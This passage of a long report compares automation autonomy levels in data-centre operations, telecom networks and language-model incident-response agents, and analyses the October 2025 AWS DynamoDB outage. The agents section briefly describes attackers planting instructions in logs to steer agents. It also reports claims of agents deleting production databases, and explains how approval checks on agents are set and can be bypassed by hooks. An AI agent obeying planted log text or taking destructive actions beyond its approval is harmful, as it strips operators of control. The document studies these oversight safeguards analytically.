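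| Choosing an action | 4 | About 8 | 4 | 7 or 8 |
| Carrying it out | By hand | Automatic | By hand | Automatic |

When Autopilot is in control, it is close to level 8 because owners can look up its changes on a dashboard but do not receive a report of each one. Gamble and Gao did not specify what the cooling system reports to its operators, so its level is less certain.

Google's cooling system skipped levels 5 and 6 when it moved on from level 4. At level 5, the software would have adjusted the machines when operators pressed a button. This would have spared operators the work of changing setpoints, but not the supervision they had also complained about. A veto at level 6 would have been little better, because the software made a new decision every five minutes and an operator who wanted a real chance to object would have had to watch all day.

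### What Google had that others may lack

Google can tolerate some mistakes by Autopilot because its software is designed to keep running when machines fail. A typical service has many tasks, and if one fails, a load balancer sends its requests to the others. If a whole cluster has trouble, other clusters can take over. Most jobs at Google can also grow and shrink easily, which is not true of all software. Java programs, for example, are often slow to release memory in their standard configuration, so lowering their memory limits may save little or cause them to crash.

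Google also owns the infrastructure and most of the software that runs on it, so it could turn Autopilot on by default for thousands of teams, show them all the same dashboard and keep the savings. Rzadca and colleagues estimate those savings at tens of millions of dollars in machine costs for their sample alone. A company with 40 servers has much less to gain from the same effort.

Historical data also matters. Autopilot suits jobs that run for weeks, and even after 14 days a job has more slack than one that has run for months. For cooling, Google had thousands of sensors, tens of millions of training examples, and engineers who could build the models and understand the plant. Luo and colleagues had to spend considerable time cleaning data and learning about the equipment before their software could control cooling elsewhere.

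The fallback may be the easiest of these advantages for other companies to copy. Most cooling plants already have rule-based controls that can take over from a learning system, much as a person running Kubernetes can switch the Vertical Pod Autoscaler (VPA) back to Off and keep the last limits that worked. A company still has to test the handover on a hot day at full load, when the plant has the least room for error.

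## Autonomy levels in telecommunications networks

Telecoms companies need a shared definition of autonomy because they buy radios, switches and management software from several makers, and one phone call may pass through equipment from all of them. If one maker calls its product "self-healing" and another calls its product "autonomous", the buyer cannot tell which still needs an engineer's approval. Google owned most of what it automated, so it did not need a definition that other companies would accept.

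The industry also had long experience of agreeing on standards, since phones on one network have to reach phones on every other. In 2019, TM Forum, an association of telecoms companies and their suppliers, began a project on autonomous networks. Its white paper *Autonomous Networks* (2019) proposed a classification that the whole industry could share.

5G, the newest generation of mobile networks, made the work more urgent. 3GPP, the body that writes technical standards for mobile networks, published its own levels in specification TS 28.100, available as ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024). It explains that traffic varies by place and time of day, so antenna settings that once gave good coverage need regular adjustment, and each adjustment must account for interference. Tovinger and Zou, the chair and vice-chair of the 3GPP group responsible, described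 the levels as a guide to reaching full autonomy step by step. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, which reports a survey of 125 people at 80 companies, lists cheaper operations and maintenance among the main reasons for automating.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, approved a third framework, Y.3173, on 6 February 2020 as a method for evaluating a network's "intelligence". ITU's *Framework for evaluating intelligence levels of future networks including IMT-2020* (2020) lists the framework's supporters as China Mobile, China Unicom, China Telecom, the equipment maker ZTE, a Beijing university and the Turkish company Turkcell.

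### Six levels and five tasks

TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) defines the six levels roughly as follows. A domain is one part of a network, such as its radio equipment.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0. Manual | Helps with monitoring, while people do everything that changes the network |
| 1. Assisted | Carries out particular repetitive jobs that people have set up |
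| 2. Partial | Runs closed loops for particular units, under fixed rules |
| 3. Conditional | Senses changes and adjusts itself in certain domains, under policies that people can reprogram |
| 4. High | Predicts problems and makes decisions across domains, using AI that continues to learn |
| 5. Full | Runs closed loops across services and domains, including those of partner companies |

A grid then assigns five tasks at each level to people, to the system or to both:

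| Task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | People | Both | System | System | System | System |
| Awareness | People | Both | Both | System | System | System |
| Analysis | People | People | Both | Both | System | System |
| Decision | People | People | People | Both | System | System |
| Intent | People | People | People | People | Both | System |

3GPP's grid matches TM Forum's in every cell, although the two bodies have different names for levels 2 to 4.

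The first four rows correspond closely to the four stages of automation, with awareness matching information gathering. The main difference is that 3GPP includes drawing up a recommended remedy in analysis, while the decision consists of evaluating the options and choosing one.

Telecoms companies also automate the tasks in a different order from IBM, which put advice before action. Execution is the first task in the grid to become fully automatic. At level 2, the system carries out every change, but people still decide on each one or write the fixed rule that triggers it.

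"Both" is the least informative entry because 3GPP lets the division of work in those cells vary by situation. At level 3, a shared decision could mean that an engineer approves every remedy, that the engineer has ten minutes to veto it, or that software handles routine faults alone and passes on the rest. Sheridan's scale would place these arrangements at different levels. TM Forum also describes level 3 in two ways, as a network that adjusts itself in its definition and as machines that assist people with decisions in the blueprint's introduction. Level 3 therefore includes both networks that advise people and networks that act on their own, and the number alone cannot show which kind a network is.

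The intent row covers policy, which the four stages and Sheridan's levels leave out. An intent is a policy that states only a goal, such as restoring service within 15 minutes. 3GPP defines intent handling as translating the goal into detailed rules and later checking whether the network met it. Engineers do both jobs up to level 3. At level 4 the system shares the jobs with them and follows instructions that people have written for the translation. At level 5 the system also writes those instructions.

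Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* describes a level 5 system as one that sets its own intents. In 3GPP's specification, intents still come from the telecoms company or a customer, and a level 5 system only works out for itself how to interpret them.

3GPP also considers the kind of work and the scope of the automation, as in IBM's three-axis adoption model. A control loop may cover one piece of equipment, one domain or several. The rating of a whole network is supposed to reflect all its parts, but the specification has no formula for combining them.

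### A faulty base station at levels 2, 3 and 4

Suppose a base station, which connects nearby phones to the network, receives new software at two in the morning and then restarts every few minutes. Neighbouring stations take on its traffic, and the management system receives 60 alarms. The division of work in this example follows 3GPP's list of fault management tasks.

**At level 2,** the system uses rules written by engineers to collect the alarms, filter out the redundant ones, recognise a single fault behind the rest and identify the station responsible. The network engineer on duty still has to find the cause of the fault, and notices that the restarts began just after the update. The engineer considers resetting the station or switching to backup hardware, but decides to go back to the old software. The system then carries out the rollback.

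**At level 3,** the system also traces the restarts to the update. If engineers have foreseen this kind of fault and written recovery rules for it, the system can also choose the rollback, and the engineer on duty may have nothing to do that night. For other faults, the engineer still chooses the remedy. Engineers also check whether the network as a whole is recovering quickly enough, and change the rules if it is not.

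**At level 4,** engineers give the system a goal, such as restoring service within 15 minutes. The system turns this goal into rules for filtering alarms, diagnosing faults and choosing remedies. It rolls back the software without approval and reports whether it met the goal. It may also predict that other stations due for the same update will fail. The engineer's job is to set goals, define how the system may interpret them and investigate any goals the system misses.

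At level 4, TM Forum's blueprint calls for every phase of fault management to be automatic except for necessary site visits and the review of high-risk commands. 3GPP's description of level 4 has no exception for high-risk commands. Under TM Forum's blueprint, if the rollback would briefly disconnect 30 other stations, the system might have to wait for an engineer's approval. The system would then still be advisory for that command, even though TM Forum rates the network as highly autonomous.

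The two bodies also treat on-site repairs differently. If the station has a broken circuit board and no spare in place, a technician must drive out and replace the board. 3GPP excludes such repairs from its grading, so even a level 5 network may need technicians. TM Forum includes them and expects a level 4 system to diagnose the fault well enough for one technician to fix it in a single visit.

TM Forum's target for level 4 fault management is an automation rate of at least 90 per cent, but the rate counts kinds of situation, not individual faults. Suppose a company automates 18 of its 20 kinds of fault, which meets the target. If the other two cause 300 of its 1,000 monthly faults, engineers still handle 30 per cent of faults. Other tasks have different thresholds. In TM Forum's level 4 example for radio network optimisation, the system must complete just over 60 per cent of routine work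 from start to finish. Engineers can therefore have very different amounts of work left under two level 4 ratings.

### Who awards the levels

A telecoms company chooses what to assess, such as fault management in its radio network, then answers a questionnaire about the tasks in the grid. The answers are weighted to produce a score. TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment* reports that two dozen companies tried this in 2024, on fault management in their radio and core networks. The first results showed that the questions needed refining before the scores could be compared, so TM Forum issued standard versions and most of the companies repeated the assessment.

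Qian Bing, a research director at China Telecom, warned that without external review every company would assess itself at level 4 by 2025. He also wanted assessments to consider whether customers had noticed any improvement, because a level 4 function that nobody uses has little value.

TM Forum launched a validation service in June 2025 after trials with six companies, including China Mobile and Telkomsel. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Autonomous networks, DTW Ignite, network APIs* explains that companies submit their self-evaluation data for an independent audit, which was previously unavailable. TM Forum had awarded 48 certificates by November 2025, according to TelecomTV's *Thai telco True boasts level 4 automation*.

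Of those, 35 went to 21 network operators at an event in Bangkok that month. The 21 included four provincial branches of China Mobile and seven of China Telecom, so they belonged to only 12 companies. The Thai company True received the highest score anyone had achieved, 4.0, for each of two tasks, but not for its network as a whole. One task was checking and maintaining the quality of individual services, for which its software analyses more than 80 performance measures. The other was saving energy by turning base stations down when few people use them and up again when demand returns.

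TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026) reports more than 35 further validations in November 2026. Tanner's *DNB and Ericsson expand Level 4 autonomy to RAN fault management* reports that the Malaysian company DNB now has a level 4 validation for fault management in its radio network, the task in the base station example.

These certificates are better evidence than self-assessment, but the auditor, TM Forum, has an interest in the results because it campaigns for its members to reach level 4. Ericsson, Huawei and ZTE contributed to TM Forum's blueprint and helped companies earn the certificates awarded in Bangkok.

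### Where companies stand

Industry-wide figures come mostly from surveys. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports TM Forum's benchmark of March 2026 and a study by the consultancy Accenture. Bain's *Accelerating Autonomous Networks* describes a 2025 survey of technology chiefs, and *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom* gives figures from NVIDIA, which makes AI chips. The table adds True's certificates for comparison.

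| Result | Who made the assessment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 21% at level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier | Staff of telecoms companies, for TM Forum | Each company's operations overall |
| 20% at level 4 or 5 | Technology chiefs, for Bain and TM Forum | Selected domains |
| 88% between levels 1 and 3 | Organisations in the industry, for NVIDIA | Each organisation |
| 79% at level 0 or 1 | Accenture's study | Each company |
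| Level 4.0 | True, with validation by TM Forum | Two tasks at one company |

The first two results are compatible, because a company can run one domain at level 4 and most of its network at level 2. The rise from 19 to 21 per cent is too small to mean much, because the margin of error is at least 7 percentage points with 125 respondents, some of them from the same companies.

Accenture's result is much harder to reconcile with TM Forum's. Accenture found only 21 per cent of companies at level 2 or higher, whereas TM Forum puts most companies between levels 2 and 3. The two studies may have covered different companies or applied different standards to the same automation. TM Forum concluded in 2026 that its evaluation tool was too subjective and general, and is working on improvements.

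In a survey of 107 telecoms companies described in TCS's *How autonomous operations can redefine CSP transformation*, only 48 per cent had ever taken a formal assessment, so some of the levels that companies report in surveys are probably informal estimates.

### The level 4 targets

In 2023 TM Forum set a target for companies to reach level 4 in key domains in 2025, its chief executive, Nik Willetts, said in Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*. Serberis (2024), in *The whole telecoms industry can learn from CSPs*, counted 14 companies that had announced plans to reach level 4 in some of their operations by 2025. According to TM Forum's blueprint, more than a dozen companies had pledged to reach it in several domains over a longer period, between 2025 and 2027.

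In the March 2025 analyst's report *Autonomous networks*, van der Lande (2025) judged that early attempts had had limited success. By November, True had its two certificates, and China Mobile was reporting level 4 in its network operations centres, where engineers monitor and control the network. Some companies met the 2025 target for particular tasks, but the industry did not reach level 4 across whole networks. In August 2026, Telefónica, which had taken part in the 2024 assessments, was still working towards introducing level 4, according to Le Maistre (2026) in *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking*.

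The targets were also limited in scope. TM Forum's plan for 2025 to 2027 concentrates on 20 selected situations and leaves more complex ones to 2028 to 2030. Most companies have lower ambitions. Heavy Reading's *Plotting a Course Toward Autonomous Operations* (2025) found that more than 60 per cent planned to reach level 3 or higher by 2028, and Accenture found that only 22 per cent expected to reach level 4 by 2030.

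### Is there less manual work?

China Mobile reports that level 4 has cut the labour needed for back-office operations and maintenance by more than 30 per cent, and the average time to repair faults and resolve complaints by 30 per cent. In a trial of predictive software in eastern Indonesia, Telkomsel reduced repair times by 6 per cent and lost traffic by 12.6 per cent. Some companies forecast that they could resolve 95 per cent of trouble tickets without human intervention.

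The companies reported these figures through TM Forum. China Mobile's savings are reported without a starting figure or a comparison with similar centres at a lower autonomy level, so new equipment or a reorganisation could account for part of them. Telkomsel's trial measured service to customers but not how often engineers had to step in.

T-Mobile's automation made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in the United States in January 2026, according to the company's chief technology officer. Engineers could hardly have made that many by hand in the time, so the figure is good evidence that the system acted at scale. It is weaker evidence that the system saved labour, because engineers working without it would probably have made far fewer adjustments.

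TM Forum also expects automation to prevent outages, the overwhelming majority of which it attributes to human error during network changes. It gives no source for this share, which is much larger than the 40 per cent IBM cited for IT systems.

The provincial branches of China Mobile and China Telecom could provide better evidence because they have reached different levels of autonomy. An outside researcher could compare certified provinces with similar uncertified ones, counting how many faults per thousand needed a person's decision before and after certification.

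### Why engineers still approve changes

Part of the reason is technical. In TM Forum's survey, 60 per cent of respondents found it very challenging to automate across domains, partly because they still run many old systems, and 61 per cent found data quality very challenging. If the records do not show which base stations depend on a particular cable, software may choose a repair that disconnects more customers, and an engineer who knows the area might stop it.

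Companies are also reluctant to give up control. TM Forum says most companies still need, among other things, a willingness to hand real-time control to automated systems before they can run without human involvement. Bain reports that industry leaders who spoke at a 2025 conference considered cultural resistance the main obstacle.

AI agents are programs that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. Telecoms companies are using them to analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, but letting them act without people remains a longer-term aim, according to *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026). Companies hesitate because they may be unable to prove what an agent did, why it did it, or whether it stayed within its limits. In September 2026, TM Forum itself urged them to restrict agents' authority and verify their actions, according to *TM Forum calls for controls on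 telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026).

Engineers need not approve every change. Bain suggested that level 4 may sometimes deliver 90 per cent of the value of level 5 at less cost and risk, and a company could apply similar reasoning to individual commands, requiring approval only for high-risk ones. If 2 per cent of its 1,000 monthly changes were high-risk, engineers would have 20 to approve, few enough to examine each one properly.

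## Language-model agents that respond to outages

IT departments can now buy AI agents that respond to outages, and they face a similar choice about which commands to approve. In such an agent, a language model reads logs and measurements from a failing system, looks for the cause, and proposes or carries out a repair. Older diagnostic software follows the same steps in every incident, using a fixed set of inputs to produce a score or a label. An agent chooses each query based on the last result, and can stop and call for help if it can't find enough evidence to continue.

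*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these tools, describes an outage in which this would help. A new release of a payment service stores data in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, and the service keeps stalling while it tries to free some. Payments slow down, the checkout retries them, and the extra traffic slows the service further until customers abandon their orders.

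The first alarm may well come from the checkout, even though the fault is in the payment service. An agent could trace slow requests from the checkout to the payment service, see that memory use is rising there, and find the responsible release by checking recent changes. Restarting the service would help only until the cache filled again, while rolling back the release would remove the cause. Operators have to decide how much of this the agent may do alone.

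### Five levels of authority

Zhao and colleagues define five levels by the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. The last column of the table shows how each level applies to the payment outage.

| Level | What the software may do | What people do | In the payment outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0. Offline analytic | Score, classify or rank the data it receives | Interpret the result and act on it | Ranks the payment service as the likeliest source |
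| L1. Copilot | Retrieve, summarise, explain and recommend | Choose the evidence and carry out every action | Summarises the alarms and suggests a rollback |
| L2. Read-only investigator | Choose its own queries | Approve the conclusions and make or approve every change | Traces the fault to the release, then stops |
| L3. Supervised operator | Prepare a limited change and carry it out after approval | Authorise the change | Rolls the release back once a person agrees |
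| L4. Bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate, and make reversible changes that people approved in advance | Write the policy and review exceptions | Rolls the release back by itself |

The word "operator" in L3's name refers to the software. Up to and including L3, every repair needs a human decision, so only L4 is closed-loop automation. L3 is close to level 5 on Sheridan's scale, where the computer acts once a person approves. L4 covers Sheridan's level 6 and most of the levels above it, so an agent that gives people five minutes to veto a rollback and one that reports the rollback the next morning are both graded L4.

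An L2 agent can gather and analyse information without approval but has no authority over repairs. Even reading carries some risk. An agent may run expensive searches repeatedly, and a log can contain text that an attacker planted to steer the agent, for instance by typing instructions into the shop's search box. Zhao and colleagues therefore want even read-only agents to have a budget, a rule for when to stop and a record of their queries.

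Giving an agent more authority requires stronger safeguards, even if its language model has improved. At L3, people need a preview of each change and a way to undo it. At L4, a company must also limit which actions the agent can take, try each change on a small part of the system first, check that the service has recovered, and be able to switch the agent off.

### What 22 systems did under test

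Zhao and colleagues graded 22 language-model systems by what each did in its evaluation, because a system's design can allow far more than anyone has tried. One system writes scripts that could repair servers under supervision. Its developers tested whether the scripts worked, but not whether they were safe on a live service, so it counts as a copilot. Another system, mABC, has several AI agents that vote on a diagnosis. It also counts as a copilot, because the agents work from evidence they are given and don't choose their own queries.

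A second scale grades the evidence.

| Grade | How researchers tested the system | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | They did not; it is a proposal | That the design is feasible |
| E1 | On a benchmark, often with faults they had injected | How accurate it is compared with other systems |
| E2 | On records of past production incidents | How it does on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
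| E3 | In a user study, beside live work, or as a component in production | That people use it |
| E4 | In a controlled comparison in production | Whether it improves recovery, and what harm it does |

Each grade applies only to the component that researchers tested. RCACopilot's data collector, for example, went into production, but its developers tested the language model's diagnoses on a year of past incidents. The collector's deployment is therefore not evidence that the diagnoses are helpful.

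Of the 22 systems, 14 were copilots, six were read-only investigators, and two, Nissist and STRATUS, reached L4. None was at L3. Twelve systems had E3 evidence, but most of it concerned advice or investigation. Nissist and STRATUS, the two systems that could make changes, had no E4 evidence.

Nissist works from troubleshooting guides, carrying out the steps its tools support and passing the rest to engineers. Its developers tried it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and did not analyse rollback. Zhao and colleagues place Nissist at L4, but this is debatable because they describe its execution as semi-automated in one passage and its developers called it a copilot.

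STRATUS has only benchmark results, but its developers gave more thought to handling mistakes. It separates the agents that investigate from the one that makes repairs, and it can undo a repair that fails. Its developers guarantee that it will not leave a system worse off, provided that nothing else changes the system at the same time, the undo restores the earlier state exactly, and the risk of each step stays within a limit. The first condition would be hard to meet in a serious outage, when several engineers may be trying repairs at once.

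Narya, an older system that predicts failures affecting virtual machines and acts to prevent them, has the only E4 result in the reviewed literature. Its developers measured outcomes in production over fifteen months. They could do this because Narya, unlike an agent that may try almost any repair, chooses from a small set of actions whose results software can check automatically.

Benchmark results suggest why evidence about repairs matters. In the 500 cases of OpenRCA 2.0, agents named the right service 76 per cent of the time but found the complete set of root causes only 21 per cent of the time. In the payment outage, an agent that stopped at the right service might restart it every hour and never roll back the release. Newer models will probably score higher, but a benchmark that checks only whether they name the right service would still miss this kind of mistake.

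Written procedures help agents as well as staff. In another test, an agent that followed standard operating procedures located 64 per cent of faults, compared with 35.5 per cent for an agent without them. A company that has documented its repairs, as IBM expected at the Managed level, can therefore use those documents to guide an agent and to limit what it tries.

The audit is a poor guide to which agents companies use. Zhao and colleagues excluded claims that appeared only in marketing, and their search ended in August 2026. A company can use an agent for years without publishing an evaluation, and researchers may prefer to publish on diagnosis because they can test it on old data without endangering a live service. The gap is clearest at L3, where the audit lists no agents even though Microsoft and Amazon both sell agents that make a change once a person approves it.

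*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, October 2026) proposes a five-level scale from automation to autonomy, with a plan for reaching level 4. Goujon, the chief technology officer of IBM Consulting France, aims to complete repairs in under a minute, avoid more than 85 per cent of incidents, and cut routine manual work by more than 75 per cent. He labels these figures as design targets, and none of the book's numbers comes from measuring his model.

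Goujon describes tests that could prove the targets wrong, which makes the targets more useful than Ganek's 2003 forecasts. Nobody can wake up, read a diagnosis and approve it within a minute, so for repairs that fast, operators would have to give their approval in advance, through policy.

### Approval in Microsoft's and Amazon's agents

The "SRE" in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent stands for site reliability engineering. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sold its product as DevOps Agent and had renamed it AWS Ops Agent by December 2026. The two companies handle approval differently.

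| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS Ops Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Needs no approval if the agent has access | On by default |
| Changing cloud resources | Needs approval in Review mode but not in Autonomous mode | Needs approval every time |
| Default for changes | Review for a new agent, Autonomous for a response plan or scheduled task | Off |
| Who approves | An administrator of the agent | An operator, whom AWS's log identifies |
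| What the customer sets | The mode of each plan or task, and the agent's permissions | The accounts and actions open to the agent |

In Review mode, the Azure agent investigates, proposes a fix and waits for approval. Microsoft's *Run Modes* gives an example in which the agent proposes restarting a slow application and warns that this may interrupt service for 30 to 60 seconds. Only an SRE Agent Administrator can approve the fix, and in an example from Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, the administrator is a manager. An on-call engineer who agrees with the diagnosis at three in the morning might still have to wake someone else to approve it.

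A new agent starts in Review, but that setting applies only where a response plan (instructions for handling a type of incident) or scheduled task has no mode of its own. The documented default for both is Autonomous. A company could therefore see Review on the agent's settings page and still have a plan that lets the agent restart live applications without asking.

In an October 2025 update, Microsoft said that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. By June 2026, its documentation listed Autonomous as the default for plans. On the same page, Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, so customers who want to follow that advice have to change the default.

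Permissions also limit the agent, which must ask for temporary access if it lacks permission for a change, even in Autonomous mode. Microsoft lets only administrators give a scheduled task created through the programming interface more autonomy than the agent's general setting. Tasks keep their existing mode in later runs, so tightening the general setting does not restrict them.

Review mode requires approval for changes to Azure infrastructure, but not for e-mails or messages to colleagues. Administrators can add rules that allow or block particular tools. They can also add "hooks", which are checks that run before or after the agent uses a tool. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, a hook may be a script or a second language model, and if it allows an action, the agent skips every lower check, including Review. An agent in Review mode could therefore make a repair that only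 another AI had approved. The system logs whenever a hook overrides a rule.

Amazon's agent could only read customers' AWS resources until 25 August 2026. That day, AWS announced "directed actions" in *What's new*. These are changes that an operator explicitly asks for, and they are off by default. To turn them on, a customer has to give the agent a role with permission to make changes in each account, then enable the feature in its settings. For each change, the agent shows the exact operation, its target and the rollback steps, and nothing runs until somebody approves.

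In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the feature three days later on two demonstration faults. For the first, Takayama deleted the rule that let an application reach its database. The agent found the cause and planned to restore the rule, but could not do so because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. For the second, a fault in a network route, Takayama approved the plan, the agent added the route, and the application recovered.

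The agent had worked out the blocked repair, and the role Takayama gave it permitted the operation, but it still lacked the authority to carry it out. For each approved change, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation, and only if it is on the list. The agent also will not delete databases and other resources, even with an operator's approval, on the grounds that people should do that with their own credentials.

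Amazon has since widened the scope of these actions but kept the approval step. The actions covered outside services connected to the agent from the start. According to AWS's *Document history*, Amazon documented a wider range of them on 20 November 2026 for services such as GitHub, which stores code, and PagerDuty, which alerts on-call staff. From 2 December, operators could run a repair plan one stage at a time, stop it partway and roll back its changes. Companies can also connect the agent to a coding tool that fixes the program itself. In a sample published by AWS, the only human step between the alarm and the corrected release is approving the code change.

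Directed actions and Azure's Review mode both belong at L3 on Zhao and colleagues' scale. Azure's Autonomous mode is closed-loop, but it meets the definition of L4 only if the customer restricts it to reversible actions. Microsoft says the agent can run any operation available through Azure's command-line tool if it has permission.

### From approval to autonomy

Microsoft recommends starting in Review mode and watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks. If operators always approve the proposals for a particular trigger, Microsoft suggests switching that trigger to Autonomous. Moving one kind of incident at a time is sensible, but a month of approvals may be very little evidence that the agent can act safely without approval.

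If a fault occurs twice a week and an agent's repair is wrong one time in ten, the probability that all eight repairs over four weeks are right is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. Many companies with this agent would therefore see a perfect month and stop requiring human approval for its repairs. The agent's chance of an unbroken run of correct repairs falls below 5 per cent only at 29 repairs, which would take more than three months. These calculations assume that operators recognise every bad repair, which becomes less likely if they have lost practice in diagnosing faults themselves.

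An operator who switches a trigger to Autonomous lets the agent choose the repair. The agent may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another, which Microsoft presents as an advantage. Eight good restarts are therefore weak evidence about what the agent will do when it chooses a different repair. A company can reduce this problem by giving the agent permission only to restart the service.

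Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter test than repeated approval. They would first let the agent investigate live incidents without making changes, then approve limited actions one by one. They would let it run in a closed loop only after small trials in production had shown that services recovered without side effects. They would also withdraw authority if the agent's tools or data changed, or if staff began to overrule it more often. Microsoft's advice does not include a comparable test of recovery, although a company could add one.

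After a year of running its agent in production, Microsoft argued that an agent needs restrictions but also enough authority to be useful. It still supported human review of irreversible changes. Amazon is trying to replace some of the checking with mathematical proof. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that on 1 December 2026 Amazon released a preview of Greenlight, a service that translates a company's rules for its agents into logic and proves that the agents cannot break them.

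Such a proof would make policy much more dependable, but it would not show that the agent's diagnosis is correct. If a rule lets the agent restart any web server, an agent that misdiagnoses the outage can follow the rule and still restart the only server that was working.

### Use and accidents

The successes that makers of these agents have published mostly concern diagnosis. According to AWS, engineers at Western Governors University used Amazon's agent to resolve a disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. The agent traced the fault to the settings of one function and found internal documentation that nobody had known about. Zenchef, another customer, found the faulty code behind a production problem in just under 30 minutes, which AWS counted as a 75 per cent reduction.

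These are single incidents that the seller chose to publish, and the two hours at the university is a guess at how long the work would have taken without the agent. Still, they suggest that a company can save a lot of time without giving an agent authority over repairs. If an operator took two of the 28 minutes to approve the fix, removing the approval would have cut the total by another 7 per cent. The case for a closed loop is stronger at night, when waiting for approval may take longer than the diagnosis.

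There is much less evidence on how customers configure their agents. Wheatley reported that most businesses have a person review critical decisions and that many users think waiting for that review defeats the purpose of automation, but gave no figures. Microsoft's defaults do not show which settings customers use, because some will follow its advice to use Review in production and others will never open the setting.

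Reports of accidents are also hard to assess. Wheatley mentioned agents that had taken critical databases offline or deleted them, but did not say whether any had been responding to an outage. When Amazon's agent went on general sale, InfoQ (2026) quoted a Reddit user who asked whether it was the one that had "dropped a production environment last month". The user gave no evidence, and the agent could not change AWS resources until August, so any real event behind the remark probably involved a different product. Outages at companies that use agents can also have other causes, such as the failure of conventional automation at Amazon in October 2025.

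A useful accident report would record who or what chose the change, which mode the agent was in, and whether the person who approved it had seen the evidence. Amazon's log ties each approved change to an operator. That helps investigators, but it may also lead to blame for someone who had two minutes to check the agent's diagnosis and plan. According to InfoQ, many developers in the same discussion objected that the product came with no model of accountability.

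## The Amazon outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, automation at AWS failed and erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region. The automation was conventional software, not an AI agent, and could make changes without anyone's approval. It could not restore the address, so engineers had to. The disruption lasted more than 14 hours. According to Heise's *AWS Outage*, it hit Amazon's own video and music streaming and crippled the messaging app Signal for hours.

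DynamoDB's servers were still running. Jacobson (2025) explained in *What is DNS?* that other computers could not find them because of a fault in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's equivalent of a phone book. A program that asked for DynamoDB's address got a reply that reported no error but contained no address.

### How the addresses stayed current

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a service like DynamoDB maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records to spread traffic over its load balancers. The records have to change whenever AWS adds capacity or equipment fails.

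Two components did this work. The Planner monitored the load balancers and regularly wrote a new plan, which listed them with weights that set each one's share of the traffic. The Enactor applied the plan. The Planner handled the first three steps of the control loop, and the Enactor handled the fourth. AWS ran three independent Enactors in separate groups of data centres, so that plans could still be applied if one failed.

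Craig Howard, who works on DynamoDB, gave more detail about the Enactors in a December 2025 talk, which Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An Enactor built a complete new set of records for each plan, then pointed the public address at that set. It kept recent sets so that an operator could return to one, and deleted very old ones to avoid running out of records.

Only one Enactor at a time could change a given address. It held a lock while the others waited and retried. Other AWS services keep such locks in DynamoDB, but this system had to work even when DynamoDB was down, so its designers stored the locks in DNS.

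### How the address disappeared

The fault was a race condition, an error that occurs only when several processes act in a particular order. Howard made up the plan numbers below for illustration.

1. Enactor A checks that plan 110 is newer than the plan in force, and starts applying it to DynamoDB's various addresses.
2. A keeps finding an address locked. It loses the lock several times in a row, which is very unusual, and falls behind while the Planner produces dozens of newer plans.
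3. Enactor B applies plan 145 to every address and starts deleting plans that are much older.
4. A finally obtains the lock for the main regional address and switches it from plan 145 back to plan 110. It does not repeat the check from step 1, which is now out of date.
5. B deletes plan 110 because it is so old. The regional address now leads to nothing.

The rollback mechanism prolonged the gap by preventing the Enactors from applying the new plans that the Planner was still producing. Whenever an Enactor switched the main address to a new plan, it also updated a second record to point to the previously active plan, so that an operator could go back to it. It made both changes in one transaction, so if either failed, both did. Plan 110 no longer existed, so the second record had no plan to point to and the transaction failed. All the Enactors ran the same code, so none of them could apply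 a new plan.

Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that together caused the failure: the multiple Enactors, the locks, the cleanup, the transactions and the rollback record. AWS had added each one to make the system more reliable or easier to understand. Later changes to the program introduced the race condition, so even a mathematical check of the original design would have missed it.

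### Fourteen hours of repairs

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm, 19 October | The regional address becomes empty |
| 12:38 am, 20 October | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 1:15 am | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair key tools |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records; customers reconnect over the next 15 minutes |
| 4:14 am | Engineers begin restarting the system that manages AWS's physical servers |
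| 5:28 am | Customers can start some new virtual servers again |
| 5:38 am | Engineers finish switching off the DNS automation in every region |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 1:50 pm | New virtual servers start normally |
| 2:09 pm | Engineers switch failover back on |
| 2:20 pm | The main disruption ends |
| 4:05 am, 21 October | Operators restore the last data warehouses |

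Engineers repaired the original fault in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the main disruption lasted almost 12 more hours because the fault had caused failures in other services.

The failure was detected immediately, but the DynamoDB team took 50 minutes to diagnose it. The team received hundreds of alarms, and engineers needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. Plans had long machine-generated identifiers instead of readable names, which slowed down tired people in the middle of the night. The team had practised for a case in which the automation stopped making progress, but many of its recovery tools relied on the Enactor, which had broken. Engineers therefore repaired some of the tools before installing a working set of records.

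The next failure was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management system must check in with every physical server every few minutes to keep a lease on it, and cannot place new virtual servers on a machine without a lease. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since 11:48 pm. When DynamoDB recovered, the system tried to renew them all and kept falling further behind.

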